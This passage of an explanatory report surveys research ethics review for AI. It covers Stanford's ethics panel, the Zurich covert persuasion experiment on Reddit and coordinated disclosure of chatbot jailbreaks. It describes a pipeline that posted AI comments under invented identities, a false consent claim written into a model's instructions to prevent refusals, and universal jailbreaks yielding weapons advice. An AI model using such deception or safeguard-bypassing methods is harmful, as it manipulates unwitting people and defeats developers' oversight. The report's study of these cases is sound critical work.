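| Might have changed the design, but had already collected the data | 1 |

Two of the four concrete changes were large. One engineering team thought it might make privacy its main research question, with monitoring people in buildings as one application. Even a review at the funding stage can come too late, as it did for the researcher who had already collected the data.

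The evaluation recorded what researchers thought soon after the review, but not what they went on to build or whether they kept their promises. It also didn't measure their attitudes beforehand or include a comparison group. A few had applied to HAI partly because they liked the idea of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. No one tested whether a second panel would have raised the same concerns. The organisers planned to ask for a short ethics update in each project's annual report, which would at least show whether a team had changed its plans.

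The panel's own comments are stronger evidence that outside readers are useful. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, including 18 of the 25 that needed no response, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned, even though the researchers had just written a statement on such issues. Many of the issues may have been minor, and the panel was in effect assessing its own work.

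### Results since 2021

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US government research funder. Bias was the most common risk, arising in 80% of HAI projects, followed by deliberate misuse (61%) and the worsening of existing inequalities (60%). These percentages measure how often each risk came up in review, so they don't show how much harm the review prevented.

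The case in the letter most relevant to AI safety involves an algorithm for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the ESR's form, the researchers realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel urged them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR voluntarily. The ESR began work on a framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

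A panel had helped a team think about an information hazard before the work was finished, which rarely happened in the cases described so far. But the ESR covers only people seeking a grant from a participating funder, so it misses company laboratories and teams that already have funding. The panel also reviews only the research plan, so it does not see the preprint that the team may post two years later.

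Other funders could copy the method. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) noted that funders tend to ask about benefits to the public, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Stanford HAI suggested that NSF add possible harms to the "broader impacts" statement applicants already write, and recruit one or two extra reviewers to assess them. The review continues at Stanford, where HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* (2026) requires both a scientific review and an ethics and society review of proposals due in August 2026.

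### Why ordinary ethics boards struggle with AI

Stanford created a new panel without changing its ethics board. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute examined existing ethics boards in a 2022 study with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. They found that boards were short of money, time and training. Members are often unpaid, and many know little about AI.

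The Ada Lovelace Institute also describes difficulties with the principles that boards apply. Medical researchers deal directly with the people they study, but an AI team may use data about millions of people it will never meet, and it is unclear what consent means for those people. Newer AI principles mostly concern developing and using products, and boards have had trouble turning them into questions for researchers. If several institutions take part in a study, each board may review it separately and apply different standards.

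Boards also struggle to predict how others will use a result, and in AI they have little time to find out. Companies were selling services that generated images from written descriptions less than a year after the initial research of 2020 and 2021.

The partners recommended that boards ask every AI team for a statement about effects on society, and recruit both experts from several disciplines and people whom the research might affect. For high-risk projects, they wanted boards to try reviewing more than once, perhaps when the team collects its data and again when it publishes. For an information hazard, the second review would have to come before any preprint. Funders could require a statement on social effects as a condition of a grant, much as Stanford does, and should help pay for board members' time. Journals and conferences could ask for a similar statement with each submission.

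### Oxford asks for speed, and WHO questions the timing

Oxford's central ethics committee started reviewing its own procedures in 2023, and in March 2024 it helped organise a half-day workshop for AI researchers and members of the university's ethics committees. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, report that participants generally considered the existing principles and committees a good basis for reviewing AI, but were less happy with the pace. A team may find a better AI method after its proposal is approved but before the study begins, so the committee has approved a method the team no longer plans to use.

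Participants suggested faster reviews, a list of AI experts for committees to consult, and periodic checks during a project. Some also feared that committees would treat a study more strictly just because it used AI.

All of the paper's authors took part in the workshop, and many of those present did AI research themselves, so they had an interest in light and rapid review. But few universities have published first-hand accounts of how they revised their procedures. (The University of Zurich also promised stricter checks, after an experiment on Reddit users became public in 2025.)

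WHO went further. Its *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), published in July and announced in September, calls the boards' way of operating not fit for purpose, partly because they examine research too early. It adds that boards in different countries may fail to coordinate, and that private companies may not submit their AI health research for review at all.

The report covers both studies that use AI for research tasks, such as analysing health data, and studies of AI tools themselves. It recommends that researchers identify risks early, and discusses how funders, journals and the committees that control access to health data could share oversight. A funder sees the plan, a data access committee usually hears from the team when it needs the records, and a journal receives the finished paper, but a company with its own money and data could avoid all three.

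| Who would act | When | What they would do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Early in the project | Identify ethical risks | WHO |
| Funders | Before awarding a grant | Require a statement on effects on society | Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Ethics boards | Before and during the project | Review quickly, consult AI experts and check again periodically | Kerasidou and colleagues |
| Ethics boards | At data collection and at publication | Review high-risk projects each time | Ada Lovelace Institute |
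| Journals and conferences | When authors submit a paper | Ask for a statement on effects on society | Ada Lovelace Institute |

### What a reviewer can know at each stage

The argument for early review is that researchers can still change their plans. Bernstein and colleagues want the discussion to happen before a team has settled on its data, models and measures of success.

A reviewer at that stage has to judge research before its results exist. The team may find nothing, or may find something far more dangerous than it expected. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that many of the harms of AI research in general become evident only in later stages. A board that tries to guess every misuse of an early idea will waste time on dangers that never arise and may still overlook one that does.

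This argument is strongest for open-ended research, but in AI safety the main risk of a study is often clear from its purpose. A team that sets out to break a chatbot's safeguards knows that success will produce a method others could misuse. A reviewer can't yet tell whether the method will work on one old chatbot or every chatbot on the market, but can ask whom the team will warn and which details it will leave out. The fictional researchers in the first section could have answered those questions in January, before they ran any tests.

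They would still have needed a second conversation in April, because the right amount of detail depends on what they found. This is the main reason to review in stages. At the start, a board could agree on what the team will do if the result is roughly as expected, and require the team to come back if the result is worse or the method changes. The 2026 US biology policy has a stricter version of this rule, a duty to stop and report.

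Reviewers can also return to a project after it ends. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (BMC Medical Ethics, 2019), Angus Dawson and colleagues argued that some researchers treat approval as a hurdle to clear and give ethics little thought afterwards. To supplement advance approval, they wanted people from ethics boards, the research team and the communities involved to look back at the ethical problems that came up and how the team had handled them.

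Following up on approved projects can help an ethics board make better decisions later, though it can't undo a harm or recall a published method. A board that never learns what happened to those projects can't tell whether it worries about the right things. Stanford could find out fairly easily, because the ESR classifies the risks and promised safeguards in every proposal. Someone could check which of the harms predicted in the 2020 proposals occurred and which safeguards the teams put in place.

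### Delay, expertise and overreach

Reviewing more kinds of risk at more stages takes more work, but there is little evidence on how long it delays AI research. The security researcher who complained of waiting three months for an ethics board was describing a single case. Stanford's exchange takes only one or two weeks, although HAI had to add time to its grant schedule for it. Almost all the researchers interviewed at Stanford said they would not have time for a more demanding process.

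Reviewers' time may be the first limit on expanding this kind of review. Stanford had about 15 panellists in its first year. With two readers for each of the 35 seed proposals, each panellist read four or five. Bernstein and colleagues consider an increase to 400 proposals, which would require each member of the same panel to read more than 50. They suggest that staff or junior researchers sort the proposals first, which they think could halve the load, but each panellist would still read about 27.

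Huang and Wittmayer, two scholars of research governance, see similar trade-offs in university research done in partnership with communities. Repeated review may slow projects and overburden staff. Giving boards wider powers and digital tools to monitor projects could create a culture of surveillance, in which researchers fill in the forms but stop thinking about the ethics.

Wider review also takes reviewers into subjects they don't know well. Stanford's panel once asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with indigenous communities near the ice sheets. The team replied that being closer to the ice did not mean a larger change in sea level, and the panel accepted the correction. A less flexible board might have insisted on an answer. A medical researcher complained that the panel raised concerns without helping to decide whether the benefits outweighed them.

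A more basic worry concerns academic freedom. One Stanford engineer feared that grant decisions would become a weighted score of scientific merit "plus like societal good". Another argued that ethical concerns about where research might lead can be a reason to do it. Safety researchers have good reason to share this worry. They study how AI could deceive people or help build weapons, and a cautious panel could reject a project because of its subject, even if the findings would help developers prevent those harms.

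Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can look for money elsewhere, but concede that this answer gets weaker if other funders adopt the same process. Their better defence is that the panel tries to improve projects and rejects them only as a last resort. Of the 16 researchers they interviewed, 11 agreed to some extent that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of those strongly preferred that it first try to resolve the problems with the team.

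One medical researcher doubted that the panel had earned such power. The researcher assumed that an ethics board gets into trouble if it approves too many harmful experiments, but that the ESR would face no consequences for a bad decision. This is a fair objection to giving the panel a veto, but a weaker one to letting it ask questions and delay funding for two weeks.

### Matching the review to the risk

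The usual response to complaints about the burden of review is to review risky projects thoroughly and the rest lightly. Oxford already sends low-risk studies to a small group, often the committee's chair and staff, and high-risk ones to the full committee. Workshop participants wanted the level of review to depend on how a study might affect people, not on whether it used AI. Huang and Wittmayer propose separate routes for low, medium and high risk, with repeated review if the risks change during the project. They suggest a university try this in one faculty before adopting it everywhere.

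The European Union used a graded system of ethics review in Horizon 2020, its main research funding programme from 2014 to 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how it worked for two of the programme's grant schemes. Every applicant filled in an ethics checklist. If a proposal was in line for funding, two or more independent experts usually screened it, and serious or complex cases got a fuller assessment. In one scheme, the funder's staff first looked at proposals that raised no obvious issues and decided whether the experts needed to see them.

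The staff check matters because researchers may not recognise that their own project needs review, as the Linux study suggests. Stanford's panellists found an issue that the researchers had not mentioned in 72% of the seed projects they approved without asking for a response. An outsider who spends ten minutes on every proposal may therefore catch more than a full committee that sees only the projects researchers have declared risky.

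## 2022 to 2025: Experiments on people who did not know they were taking part

Briefly reviewing every research proposal misses people who don't have to submit one. In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, posted a video about GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on several years of messages from 4chan, an anonymous public forum. The messages came from a board notorious for racist abuse. Before announcing the model, he had used it to post thousands of messages on the same board, where people argued with it without knowing it was software. No ethics board had reviewed his plan.

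Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, which restricted access and then disabled downloads. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote an open letter condemning the deployment, and hundreds of researchers signed it. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but saw none for letting the model post on the board. Kilcher called the project a prank and said his critics had not pointed to any concrete harm. Although a few thousand more insults would have been hard to notice on that board, he couldn't know who was reading them, and nobody else had weighed the risk.

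In January 2023, Rob Morris wrote on Twitter about an experiment at Koko, a nonprofit he had co-founded. People seeking emotional support on Koko receive short replies from other users. Koko had let these helpers send replies drafted by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and about 4,000 people had received support this way. Morris wrote that recipients rated these replies more highly than purely human ones, but that the replies stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, so Koko dropped the feature.

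Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress and asked why it had not sought their consent or an ethics review. Morris answered that users had known about the feature and that the usual consent rules did not apply. If users did know, his thread had described the trial badly. Before the first message went out, an ethics board would have asked him what he planned to tell users.

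Unlike Kilcher and Morris, the researchers who experimented on Reddit users two years later answered to a university board, which gave them good advice.

### A debate forum as a laboratory

On r/changemyview (CMV), a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum is attractive to people who study persuasion because deltas are a public record of posters conceding a point.

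Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* put the total at 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas. The researchers set out their method in an unsigned abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*:

1. Software filtered out posts that could not be answered without knowledge of events after 2023.
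2. It assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and reading difficulty.
3. In the generic condition, the AI models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the team used a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.
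4. The models produced 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament.
5. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically of about a quarter of an hour. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

Many of the replies used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found accounts posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. The researchers later argued that none of the comments "advocate for harmful positions", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Yet The Decoder described one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. Either the researcher who checked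 that comment missed the argument, or the team defined harm very narrowly.

In its instructions for profiling users, the team also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* printed the instruction. The team presumably wanted to stop the model from refusing. Having written the instruction, the team can hardly have overlooked the question of consent.

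### Advice the researchers could ignore

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had considered the project and called it "exceptionally challenging". According to a university spokesperson quoted by 404 Media, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. CMV bans undisclosed AI-written comments, but the researchers posted hundreds of them without informing participants.

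They could do so because the committee's opinions are recommendations without legal force. Switzerland's Human Research Act, in force since 2014, covers research into human diseases and the structure and function of the body. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guidance for applicants, explains that such projects must go to the ethics committee of the canton, the Swiss equivalent of a state. Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose of the research, not the method. Measuring heart rates to learn about the heart falls under the Act, while only recording behaviour usually doesn't. Research on changing strangers' political opinions therefore normally goes to the faculty committee.

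Since February 2021, that committee has worked under the rules of procedure in the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020). It reviews a project when the project's leader applies, and gives a positive or negative opinion within two months. It can attach conditions to a positive opinion. The rules contain no penalty for researchers who ignore a condition, and give the committee no power to stop a study.

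They also bind the committee's members to secrecy, which made it easy to give outsiders a misleading impression. The abstract described the study as "approved by the University of Zurich's Ethics Committee", and the researchers gave CMV's moderators an approval number. Neither the abstract nor the message the moderators quoted mentioned the three pieces of advice. A reader would naturally have assumed that the committee was content with the study as the team carried it out.

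Keeping an ethics committee's advice non-binding has some merit. A faculty committee that meets every two months and reads mostly harmless surveys should not be able to stop a colleague's work because its members dislike the subject. It may also get franker applications if researchers see it as a source of help. But the committee had singled this project out as unusually difficult and told the team to follow the forum's rules. The university could have kept the advice non-binding and still required anyone who rejected it to give a dean written reasons before starting. It could also require researchers who cite the committee's approval to publish the committee's conditions beside it, which would take almost no effort.

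### A change without a new review

The forum's moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the study also changed after the committee had seen it. They said the committee had authorised arguments based on values, but the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" during the experiment without consulting it first. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which cover several related studies whose details are still open.

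The September 2025 guidance still has this provision. A group application can cover up to four years of work, and the committee expects plans to change. Researchers must apply again only if a change switches an answer from "No" to "Yes" on a checklist about their study, and they are responsible for checking this.

Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022) illustrates this. The form does not name Zurich, but it bears the committee's German name and closely matches the university's current checklist. It includes questions about whether people will take part without knowing it and whether the researchers will deliberately mislead them. For a plan to post undisclosed AI comments, both answers are "Yes" from the start, and they stay the same if the researchers then decide to profile each poster.

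Another question is about asking participants for sensitive information. The Zurich team didn't ask for any and instead used software to guess it. A careful researcher might decide that this profiling increased the risk of psychological harm and therefore change their answer to a different question, but the person making that judgment would be the one who wanted to go ahead.

A study that was worrying at the outset can therefore become much more intrusive without a new review, even though a harmless one has to return to the committee at the first sign of trouble. The committee could instead ask to see any change that affects a point it had commented on. It had asked the Zurich team to justify its approach better, so under that rule a new approach would have gone back to the committee.

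### The moderators complain

In March 2025, the researchers wrote to CMV's moderators, who had known nothing about the experiment. They apologised for breaking the ban on AI comments but thought the subject important enough to justify doing so, and said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They enclosed a link to a first draft of their results. The team had written the abstract even earlier, while the experiment was "still ongoing", promising to inform the community afterwards.

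The moderators filed a complaint with the university. They asked for an apology, an internal review, and a rule requiring researchers to get moderators' explicit permission before experimenting on a forum's users. They also asked that the study not be published. On 26 April, after more than a month of exchanges with the researchers, they told the whole forum about the experiment.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* also quoted Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab. She was more worried about the forum than about individual posters, and asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to human beings and whether the forum could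 serve its purpose if they didn't.

An ordinary ethics review can easily miss Gilbert's point that the damage to trust falls on everyone who uses the forum, including people who never saw one of the comments. Most of the posters had only argued with a stranger about something like teachers' pay, and a board that looked at them one by one might well find the risk small, as the university did. The Linux study similarly harmed Minnesota researchers who had nothing to do with it.

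In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, said that people who take part in a study are doing researchers a service, so they must be told about the risks even when these are low. The committee's current guidance requires researchers who deceive participants to tell them immediately after collecting the data, and those who gather data covertly to get written consent before using it. In the Zurich case, most posters' first chance to learn of the experiment came from the moderators.

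Reddit banned the remaining accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling of users, but told SWI swissinfo.ch that she first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers were responsible.

The researchers worked in a field where ethical review was not a firm habit. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 survey of studies using Reddit data, which found that only 13.9% mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Most research of this kind, though, only involves reading what people have already posted. The moderators had helped with many earlier studies and were happy to supply data, but they objected to a team that manipulated members without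 asking.

### What the results are worth

The figures below are the team's own and have not been through peer review.

| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

On these numbers, the AI was three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human users, and the personalised version did better than 99% of them. The researchers wrote that this approached levels of persuasion that experts associate with existential risk from AI.

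The comparison with people is much weaker than it looks. The team assigned posts at random among the three AI conditions, so those can fairly be compared with one another, but nobody assigned posts to the human users. The human figure includes anyone who dashed off a reply on the way to work. The AI accounts had 16 drafts and a judge for every comment, and could claim whatever life story suited the argument. An experienced debater who lied as freely might also have earned more deltas. (The team did check whether its accounts had benefited from replying quickly, and reported that they had not.)

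The team analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts its accounts had commented on, because the others were no longer on the forum. If people were more likely to delete their posts when the AI's argument failed to persuade them, the remaining posts would make the AI look too persuasive. The moderators also questioned the study's design, including its use of different models for different parts.

Comparing the personalised and generic conditions is fairer. Personalised comments did better by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points either way if the groups were about equal in size. The study found no clear sign that personalisation helped, though it was too small to rule out a useful effect. The profiling this required was among the most intrusive things the team did, and according to the moderators, the committee had never reviewed it.

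The researchers stressed that no user had ever said they suspected the comments came from AI. But Reddit had already detected some of the accounts and removed them for breaking its terms of service by the time the team wrote to the moderators. Reddit has since improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

### Whether to publish

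The chair of the ethics committee answered the moderators' complaint before they went public. The committee had investigated and formally warned the project's leader, but it had no legal authority to prevent publication. The university did not want to prevent it either. It considered the risks minimal and the insights important, so it thought suppressing the study would be "not proportionate".

The moderators rejected this, arguing that publication would encourage other researchers to experiment on online communities and that losing the paper was a reasonable penalty for breaking the rules. They also saw little value in the insights, since OpenAI had recently tested the persuasiveness of its models with a downloaded copy of CMV discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

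By 29 April, three days after the moderators' post, the researchers had decided not to publish. The university said the decision was their own. This was probably true in the formal sense, since nobody had the authority to block publication, just as the committee's advice had not been binding. But the researchers were facing a public outcry and legal demands from Reddit.

The main argument for withholding the paper is deterrence, as in Newson and Lipworth's defence of the journals' rule. It is stronger here than against a team that did not realise it needed approval, because the Zurich researchers knew the forum's rule and deliberately broke it against a committee's advice. They wrote up results while the experiment was running, so they clearly wanted to publish, and losing the paper was a real penalty.

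The opposing argument is that the harm is already done and that withholding the results wastes whatever was learned. In a medical trial, this argument is persuasive in large part because volunteers gave their time or blood in the hope that others would benefit. CMV's users did not volunteer, and the moderators who spoke for them wanted the study withheld.

The public still has a real interest in the findings. Earlier studies, which the team cited, had already found that AI could match or beat people at persuasion, but mostly with paid participants who knew they were being observed, unlike people on a real forum. Anyone who wants to manipulate an election can run the Zurich experiment in secret and keep the results private, so people defending against such manipulation have good reason to want evidence from real forums. The weak human comparison and the missing posts make this study less useful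 to them, but a full paper with its data would have let other researchers judge that for themselves.

The decision not to publish came after the researchers had circulated the abstract. Public access to it was closed by 30 April, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy and the press had reported the main figures. As a result, the claim that AI is up to six times as persuasive as people is now in circulation without the data or detailed methods that would let anyone test it.

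If the aim was to deny the researchers a reward, the university could have let an independent group release the data and a plain description of the method, with a note on how the team obtained the data but without the researchers' names. The researchers were already anonymous, so they would have gained nothing. To respect the guidance on covert data, the group would first have had to write to the posters and leave out those who refused, which would have shrunk an already small sample. The moderators might still object that any release makes another intrusion more tempting, but it would have been more useful than an abstract nobody can check.

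Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and her colleagues retracted a paper after complaints from the community they had studied and from other researchers, even though they had reported getting ethical approval. They also apologised for the distress the paper had caused. In Zurich, similar groups objected before a paper was published.

### Asking first at ICLR

In early 2025, three companies tested whether AI could write papers good enough for ICLR workshops, which in a sense made the volunteer peer reviewers their test subjects.

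Sakana AI, a Japanese company, arranged its test with the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers beforehand. Researchers from the University of British Columbia took part, and an ethics board there approved the test. Reviewers knew that some of the papers might be AI-written, but not which ones. One of Sakana's three papers scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it before publication.

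Two start-ups, Intology and Autoscience, also announced that papers by their AI systems had passed review at ICLR workshops. An ICLR spokesperson told TechCrunch that neither company had informed the organisers in advance. Several academics complained that the companies had used reviewers' unpaid work to get publicity. Each reviewer spent a few hours at most, but would otherwise have spent that time on a paper whose authors wanted the advice.

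Sakana's arrangement weakens the Zurich team's claim that disclosure would have made its study unfeasible. The team could have proposed a notice on the forum that some comments over the coming months might come from AI, without identifying the accounts. Posters would have become warier and awarded fewer deltas, but they would have been wary of everyone because they could not tell which comments were AI-written. So the researchers could still have compared the three AI conditions with one another and with human users, though they would have learned less about how people respond when they suspect nothing.

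CMV's moderators say they would have refused permission. ICLR's organisers had an interest in finding out whether AI-written papers could get past their reviewers, while CMV's moderators consider keeping undisclosed AI off the forum a core value. The researchers would then have had to go elsewhere, perhaps to a forum of their own with willing members, and work with a smaller and less natural sample, as most research that depends on consent does.

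### What Zurich changed

After the scandal, the ethics committee announced that it planned to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments. By spring 2026, its checklist included a question about community norms. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) requires researchers whose participants belong to a platform or group with its own norms to consider whether the study fits those norms. According to the accompanying notes, which specifically mention online platforms, researchers often need to work with representatives of the group. The 2022 form has no such question. The committee added it at some point between the two versions, possibly before the Reddit experiment became public.

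The Zurich team would have had to answer "Yes" to the new question, because it knew that its comments broke the forum's rules, but that answer might not have led to a review. Under the 2022 form, a researcher who answered "Yes" to any of the main questions had to apply to the committee. In the 2026 form, an application is only "recommended", and the committee's opinion is itself only a recommendation. The change in wording may have had nothing to do with the Reddit case, but it weakened the requirement after the committee had promised stricter review.

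A funder or journal can still require an application, and the checklist has a question about that too. The committee also refuses to register a study once data collection has begun, so researchers who need its registration for a journal still have to apply before then.

Some of the committee's other advice still does not cover experiments inside online communities. University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (September 2025), a list of dos and don'ts, covers paid online participants, deception and studies in which participants interact. It allows deception only if the expected benefit outweighs it and no honest method would work. The committee tells researchers who want to use a real company's name in a deceptive advertisement to get the company's official permission, but it has no equivalent advice on deceiving members of a forum.

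The moderators had wanted a firm rule that researchers must have permission. The 2026 notes instead allow researchers to depart from a local rule if they weigh the decision carefully and justify it. This flexibility is reasonable because a rule that gave every platform a veto would let a company block research into its own conduct, for example by banning the test accounts a researcher needs to find out whether its software discriminates. But CMV's moderators were defending the people in the experiment, and the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission without giving Reddit any say over studies of Reddit itself.

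## 2023 to 2026: Dangerous findings are released in stages

Some findings are dangerous in themselves, such as a method for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot. Asking permission before posting could have protected the Reddit users in the Zurich study, but it does not help with findings like these. Someone has to decide who learns of them first and how much everyone else learns later. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. From 2023, biologists and AI researchers applied the same idea to findings and data, and took much of the procedure from computer security.

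### How software flaws become public

In the 1990s, some security researchers published every software flaw they found, to force companies to repair their products. The companies preferred secrecy. Coordinated disclosure grew out of that dispute, and usually works like this:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The company has a fixed period to build and distribute a repair.
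3. The researcher and the company publish the flaw, so that users know they need the repair.
4. If the company has done nothing by the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway.

According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports of flaws between researchers and software companies since 1988. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days for a repair before publishing a flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret by never repairing it.

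The fictional chatbot team in the first section finished its tests on 27 March. If it had warned the companies that day and waited 90 days, it would have posted its preprint on 25 June. The companies would have had time to respond, but the preprint would still have appeared eight days before the first ethics reviewer reported.

### Where the procedure fits AI badly

Failure-First, a small project that publishes its own reports on attacks against AI models and AI-controlled robots, lists three assumptions behind coordinated disclosure: the company can fix the flaw in time, the flaw belongs to particular products from identifiable companies, and publishing after the fix helps the public more than it helps attackers. The project was writing about robots, and if a robot causes harm by obeying an ordinary instruction in a dangerous place, there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

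The same assumptions hold less well for chatbots. A jailbreak, which is a way to bypass a model's safeguards, often works on models from several companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Universal jailbreaks work for many kinds of harmful request. The fictional team found its flaw in four chatbots, so if one developer repaired its chatbot within a week and announced the fix, attackers would know what to try on the other three.

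Researchers may not know whom to warn. Failure-First tests models through a service that resells access to many developers' systems, and says identifying the developer behind a model isn't always easy. Some developers also let anyone download their models, and they can't fix the copies people already have.

Whether jailbreaks can be repaired is disputed. Google says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason for keeping them out of its disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some defences can block a whole class of attacks when given a few examples. Both may be right, because a developer can block a known attack quickly without being able to show that a similar one will fail. A repair therefore gives less assurance for a chatbot than for a web browser.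 This is a good reason to publish fewer details after a repair, but not to refuse reports.

### The 2025 proposal for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argued that AI had no culture of reporting flaws, few channels for doing so and no legal protection for outside testers. It recommended three practices from software security. Testers should submit flaw reports, and Longpre's team began building a form that would be quick to fill in. Developers should run disclosure programmes and coordinate with one another on flaws that affect many models. Developers should also offer safe harbours, promising not to punish people who test their systems in good faith.

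By August 2026, developers had adopted only parts of this. The table follows Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

| Developer | Where to report a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for weapons-related output | A programme that pays for reports | The researcher must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get consent before revealing anything |
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks using its Fable 5 model | An open programme without payment | No non-disclosure agreement; the researcher may tell other affected developers, and may publish once the timing is coordinated |
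| OpenAI, for weapons-related output | A programme that pays for reports | The researcher must be accepted; all findings fall under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | A general safety email address | Outside the company's paid programme |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks are excluded from its disclosure programme |

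Anthropic opened its cyber programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why the company is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons. The timing supports their conclusion, but there is also a case for handling weapons information more strictly, because the targets of a chemical weapon can't be repaired the way software can.

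In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address, one of the weaker reporting channels, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging such reports, since a written record could later help someone prove negligence. They point out that OpenAI at first supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Companies could also fail to respond because they have too few staff to handle reports.

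Their article is advocacy. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and both men would benefit from better channels. Their description of the rules is still fairly easy to check, because much of it comes from the companies' published terms.

Safe harbours have made the least progress. Testing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, so a researcher who reports a flaw may be admitting to a breach of contract. Companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so the legal protections in those programmes may not apply.

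### A clearinghouse for several developers at once

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do for AI what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports all year and grade them by a common standard. It would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards it would release statistics on how long each developer took and help the researcher publish.

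This would handle a flaw shared by four chatbots better than four separate programmes can. Developers currently grade reports themselves, often by criteria that researchers cannot see, and have a commercial reason to call a flaw minor. Anthropic and several other companies published a common scale for cyber jailbreaks, but weapons-related reports had no equivalent that all the leading developers used.

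A clearinghouse would also hold the most dangerous jailbreaks in one place, which would make it attractive to thieves. It would need developers' cooperation because it could not repair their models. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Developers can choose whether to engage with it.

In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrowing the non-disclosure agreements. Researchers would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers.

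### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

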